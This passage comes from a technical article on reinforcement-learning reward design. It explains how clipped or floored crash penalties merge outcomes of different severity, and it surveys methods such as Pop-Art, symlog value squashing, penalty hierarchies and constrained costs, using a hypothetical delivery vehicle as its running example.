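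Most of the bounds in earlier sections don't rest on such a judgement. The Atari clip and C51's range, for example, are training settings. If the delivery vehicle's floor were a judgement about value, it would mean that killing someone is no worse than losing the reward from ten deliveries. No designer would defend that view, but an agent trained with the floor acts as if it were true.

Climate economists have also inherited bounds and formulas. Weitzman mentions a set of published probability curves for global warming that had all been adjusted to give no chance of more than 10°C, although not all the original studies ruled it out. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he objects that standard models assume damage grows with the square of the temperature change, even at extreme temperatures, mainly because economists are used to that formula. Other formulas fit the damage from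 mild warming equally well but imply very different damage from severe warming.

Weitzman recommends that economists show how their conclusions change under several such formulas. Designers can do the same with a penalty by varying the bound and checking whether the preferred policy changes. In the earlier comparison of frequent scrapes with rarer fatal crashes, a different policy earns the higher average proxy return once the constant penalty passes 18.6. The accidents are the same on either side of that value, so a designer who saw the switch would know that the ranking depended on the bound.

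## Ways to keep severity in the objective

Clipping a reward loses information, but designers can keep learning stable without clipping. A critic can learn from rescaled values and convert its predictions back to the original scale, so the reward itself doesn't change. Whether the agent still pursues the original objective depends on whether the critic averages before or after rescaling. These methods can't add differences in severity that the reward leaves out, so the penalties must already reflect how bad each outcome is.

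### Pop-Art

Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues tested against clipping on Atari, keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critic's targets. The network predicts a normalised number $n$, and the critic's actual estimate is $\sigma n+\mu$. For each new target $Y$, the method takes three steps:

1. It updates the statistics, using a small step size $\beta$ and a running average $\nu$ of squared targets:

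$$\mu'=(1-\beta)\mu+\beta Y,\qquad \nu'=(1-\beta)\nu+\beta Y^2,\qquad \sigma'=\sqrt{\nu'-\mu'^2}.$$

2. It rescales the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the network's last layer, so that every converted prediction stays exactly as it was:

$$w'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

3. It trains the network towards the normalised target $(Y-\mu')/\sigma'$.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has had scrapes 1% of the time and no worse accidents, so $\sigma$ is about 1.1, and then has a fatal crash. With $\beta=0.0001$, the crash raises $\sigma$ to about 100, and the network trains on a target of about −100 instead of −10,000. No normalized target can be further from zero than $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, which here is just under 100. The critic's estimates can still go lower, because they are multiplied by $\sigma$. A loss of a million would also become a target of about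 −100, but $\sigma$ would then be about 10,000, so the multiplication would restore the difference.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the method on a task with rare, extreme targets. A network had to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, the extreme targets required such a small learning rate that the network learned almost nothing between them. Normalising without the second step allowed a larger learning rate, but each extreme target made the predictions for other numbers worse. The network learned much better with the full method.

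On Atari, they also measured gradient norms, which show how strongly each training step changes the network. With Pop-Art, the typical norms for 95% of games lay roughly between 1 and 20, less than two orders of magnitude apart. The range was almost four orders of magnitude with clipped rewards and more than six with raw rewards. Pop-Art evened out the updates better than clipping did, without changing the rewards.

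The benefit is clearest when one agent has to learn many games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single network on 57 Atari games, with a separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each game. The table shows its median score, where 100% is human performance:

| | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
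| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Removing the clip ruined the agent without Pop-Art but lowered the median score of the agent with Pop-Art by less than four percentage points. A control agent with separate value outputs for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than the plain agent, so the extra outputs do not explain the gain. These results are strong evidence that stable learning does not require clipped rewards, although a median score gives little information about rare disasters.

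Asterix comes closer to testing those because it has an accidental reward of −1,000,000. *Return-based Scaling* shows that Pop-Art's scale jumped on that game and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. The paper's own method divides the critic's errors by a factor based on all the rewards and returns the agent has seen. That factor changes slowly, and learning stayed stable.

The order of the steps also matters if the agent uses $\sigma$ to scale changes to its policy, as Hessel and colleagues' agent does. They change the policy before updating the statistics, but mention that designers could do the reverse. If the agent updated $\sigma$ with each return first, their $\beta$ of 0.0003 would limit the push on the policy from any single crash to about 58, whether the loss was 10,000 or a million. Only the critic would still record the difference between those losses.

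### Squashing values and converting them back

Pop-Art rescales everything by the same factor at any given moment. Other methods shrink large values more than small ones, and these can change the objective. *Observe and Look Further* replaces reward clipping with the function

$$h(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\bigl(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\bigr)+0.01z .$$

The critic stores squashed values. To update one, it converts the next situation's value back with the inverse function, adds the reward, and squashes the sum. The paper proves that this leads to the right policy if the environment is deterministic. If outcomes are random, the critic averages squashed numbers, and converting that average back does not give the true average. The paper acknowledges that the result may then differ.

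For the delivery vehicle, the reward for a completed trip becomes 0.42 and the reward for a fatal crash becomes −199. The agent then drives whenever the chance of a fatal crash is below 0.21%, which is 21 times the risk the true values justify. This threshold is far better than the 9.1% under the floor, but the transformed reward is still a different objective from the one the designer wrote.

Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, show how a related function can change which action an agent prefers. One action leads to a state worth 1. The other leads to a state worth $2/p$ with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the episode, so it is worth 2 on average. When $p$ is small, the agent can prefer the certain 1. The function treats gains and losses symmetrically, so the agent can also prefer a small chance of a large loss to a certain small loss.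 In one version, a certain loss of 1 counts as 0.41 and a 1% chance of losing 200 counts as 0.13, so the agent takes the gamble even though it loses twice as much on average.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) corrected this in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic first moves a fraction $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ of the way from its old estimate to the new target in ordinary units. It then moves its stored value part of the way towards the logarithm of the result. Because negative numbers have no logarithm, it keeps separate estimates for gains and losses. They prove that the critic reaches the correct values even with random outcomes, if $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ shrinks to zero and the two step sizes together meet the usual conditions.

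In their experiments they kept $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ at 0.1, which would be much too large for rare disasters because $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ has to be well below the probability of the disaster. Suppose 0.1% of trips end in a fatal crash and the expected loss from crashes is 10. With their Atari settings for the logarithm and small steps on the log scale, the estimate settles at about 0.002 when $\beta_{\text{reg}}=0.1$ and at about 9.5 when $\beta_{\text{reg}}=0.0001$.

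Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, avoid the problem in a different way. Their agent, DreamerV3, handles more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It squashes some quantities with

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),$$

which turns −10,000 into −9.2. For random quantities such as returns, however, its critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, as C51 does. The values are close together near zero and get exponentially further apart, out to about 485 million in each direction. The critic multiplies each value by its probability in the original units, so it can represent the true average of any returns within that range. The size of an update depends on the probabilities and not on the values, so a crash does not cause a huge one.

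This spacing also avoids C51's trade-off between range and precision. With 255 values, neighbouring values around −10,000 differ by about 17%, while those near zero are less than 0.2 apart. DreamerV3 uses only the average, and its training targets replace more distant events with predicted averages. A designer who wanted CVaR would have to change those targets.

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added these techniques to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used training method. On Atari games with raw rewards, the techniques recovered most of the performance of PPO with clipping. Clipped PPO remained slightly ahead, which helps to explain why designers still use clipping. Symlog helped most by far, while the fixed set of values seemed to hurt performance. But their critic averaged on the squashed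 scale before converting back, so the experiments did not test the version that preserves averages.

### Penalties that grow with the harm

If a reward has a constant crash penalty, none of these methods helps, and the designer has to change the penalty. The simplest change is to make it grow with impact speed or damage. This requires measuring speed or damage at the moment of the accident and choosing a curve steep enough to reflect the true loss. For example, a penalty proportional to the square of the speed, set to 10 for a scrape at 1 metre per second, reaches only about 1,900 at 50 km/h, which is less than a fifth of the true loss if the crash kills someone.

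A penalty based on speed alone is also the same for hitting a bollard as for hitting a pedestrian, so the formula needs to include who or what the vehicle hit. Vehicle damage is no better a measure, because it stops rising once the vehicle is a write-off, however many people are hurt.

### A hierarchy of penalties

Designers who cannot measure harm continuously can sort accidents into categories with increasing penalties. The categories must be far enough apart that many minor accidents do not add up to more than a major one. Suppose an episode is a day of $n$ trips, each completed trip earns $g$, and $C_k$ is the penalty for category $k$. Any day with an accident in the next category scores below every day without one if

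$$C_{k+1}>nC_k+(n-1)g .$$

With 30 trips, $g=1$ and a penalty of 10 for a scrape, the penalty for an injury must exceed 329. If the designer sets it at 330, the penalty for a death must exceed 9,929. With discounting, the gaps must be wider because a severe accident late in the episode counts for less.

This rule ranks days but does not make the penalties the right size. If an injury has a true loss of 1,000, a penalty of 330 makes the agent accept about three times as much risk of injury as it should. The rule can also make penalties too large. In an episode with 1,000 possible accidents, the category two levels above a scrape needs a penalty of more than 10 million, and tiny probabilities of that outcome start to dominate every decision.

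The highest category still treats all the outcomes in it as equally bad. If that category is "fatal crash", the agent has no reason to prefer a crash that kills one person to a crash that kills five.

### Separate costs with separate limits

Constrained reinforcement learning usually has one cost and one limit, the form that Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, describe. A designer can give each type of harm its own cost $c_k$ and limit $d_k$:

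$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{k,t}\Bigr]\le d_k\ \text{ for every }k .$$

In the earlier example of a tight parking space and a dangerous motorway junction, suppose the limits were one scrape per 100 trips and one fatal crash per 100,000 trips. These limits would force the agent to avoid the junction but let it keep using the parking space.

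With a separate limit for each category, the designer doesn't have to decide how many scrapes are as bad as a death, but does have to choose the limits and find enough data to enforce them. Showing with 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen on fewer than one in 100,000 trips takes about 300,000 trips without a fatal crash. Lagrangian methods have a related weakness, because they lower the penalty weight for fatal crashes towards zero if none occur during training.

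Limiting the number of deaths, rather than the number of fatal crashes, makes a crash that kills five people count for more than a crash that kills one.

### Rewards in money

Pricing outcomes in money puts harms and benefits on the same scale. If a delivery is worth 10 dollars, FMCSA's average cost for a fatal truck crash equals the value of about 1.5 million deliveries. An agent that maximises average profit after these costs would accept a fatal crash risk of at most 1 in 1.5 million per trip. The true loss of 10,000 in the delivery example is small by comparison.

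Every harm that matters needs a price, because a harm without one counts as zero. The price needs to include the cost to everyone affected, because a company's own liability is limited. Using FMCSA's average for all fatal crashes would again assign the same cost to crashes with one death and crashes with several, but a designer can avoid this by adding up the cost for each victim. The rewards would then range from ten dollars to many millions, so the critic would need a method such as Pop-Art or exponentially spaced values.

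### Graded and binary costs in ShieldVLA

In a September 2026 experiment, Tayal and Nambi compare graded with binary safety signals for training robots that act on camera images and written instructions. During training, a separate model scores each image on measures such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. The method combines these scores and calibrates them against a label that records only whether anything unsafe happened in the episode. A safety critic then predicts the worst score still to come. Where the critic predicts safety, the policy learns only from the task reward, and elsewhere it learns only to become safer.

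For the comparison, they replaced the graded score with 1 when the robot was safe and −5 in a collision, and kept the critic and the switching rule the same. Success means reaching the goal without any violation, and safety cost is the average total per episode:

| Task | Success, binary | Success, graded | Safety cost, binary | Safety cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
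| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The graded signal mainly improved task success, which rose in three of the four tasks, though by only three percentage points in household navigation. In the two tasks with large gains, the safety cost more than doubled. Tayal and Nambi explain that a binary signal gives the critic no information until a collision happens, so it switches to safety too early and too often.

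The experiment provides little evidence about severity, because the graded score reflects how close or likely a violation is, not how much harm it would do. In TurtleBot navigation, the reported cost counts the time steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle. Successful episodes have no violations, so all of the cost comes from unsuccessful ones. The graded agent succeeded more often than the binary agent, but the 46% of its episodes that were unsuccessful averaged 15 steps too close to an obstacle, compared with about 4 for the binary agent's unsuccessful episodes.

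The safety critic would work well with a signal that measured harm. It predicts the worst future violation rather than the sum of all future violations, so many small ones cannot outweigh a severe one.

### Checking the delivery vehicle for merged outcomes

A designer can look for compression before training starts by listing possible outcomes in order of true loss, including some worse than anything expected in training. They can then write the proxy penalty beside each outcome and look for repeated values. The table shows these penalties for the original floor of −10 and for a floor lowered to −10,000, along with the indifference probability for each outcome.

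| Outcome | True loss | Penalty, floor −10 | Penalty, floor −10,000 | Acceptable risk, true values | Acceptable risk, floor −10 | Acceptable risk, floor −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Serious injury | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| One death | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| Five deaths | 50,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.002% | 9.1% | 0.01% |

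The original floor gives all four accidents the same reward. The lower floor does this only for the last two, and the agent accepts five times too much risk of the worst one. The designer can detect this by adding another row to the list. Searching for repeated values won't find outcomes where the proxy shrinks the difference in severity but does not remove it, so the designer should also compute $\kappa$ for each pair of neighbouring outcomes, or compare the acceptable risks as in the table.

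The last step is to test trained policies and score them on the true losses. Suppose one policy prefers the motorway and another prefers back roads, and each completes a test of a million trips:

| | Motorway policy | Back-road policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trips | 990,000 | 985,000 |
| Scrapes | 9,900 | 14,970 |
| Crashes with a serious injury | 90 | 29 |
| Crashes with one death | 10 | 1 |
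| Average proxy return, floor −10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Average true return | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| CVaR of the proxy at $\alpha=2\%$ | −4.5 | −7.3 |
| True CVaR at $\alpha=2\%$ | −14.0 | −9.2 |

Both proxy scores favour the motorway policy, even though the back-road policy does better on both true scores. A designer who looked only at the training reward would choose the wrong policy, and switching to CVaR would make that choice look even clearer.

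A short test could miss the motorway policy's risk of killing someone, because the policy has only about a 10% chance of causing a death in 10,000 trips. Designers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and weight the results by their real frequency, or fit a curve to the tail of the loss distribution. Either way, they need to record the true loss of each accident during testing, because the proxy reward is −10 for every accident.
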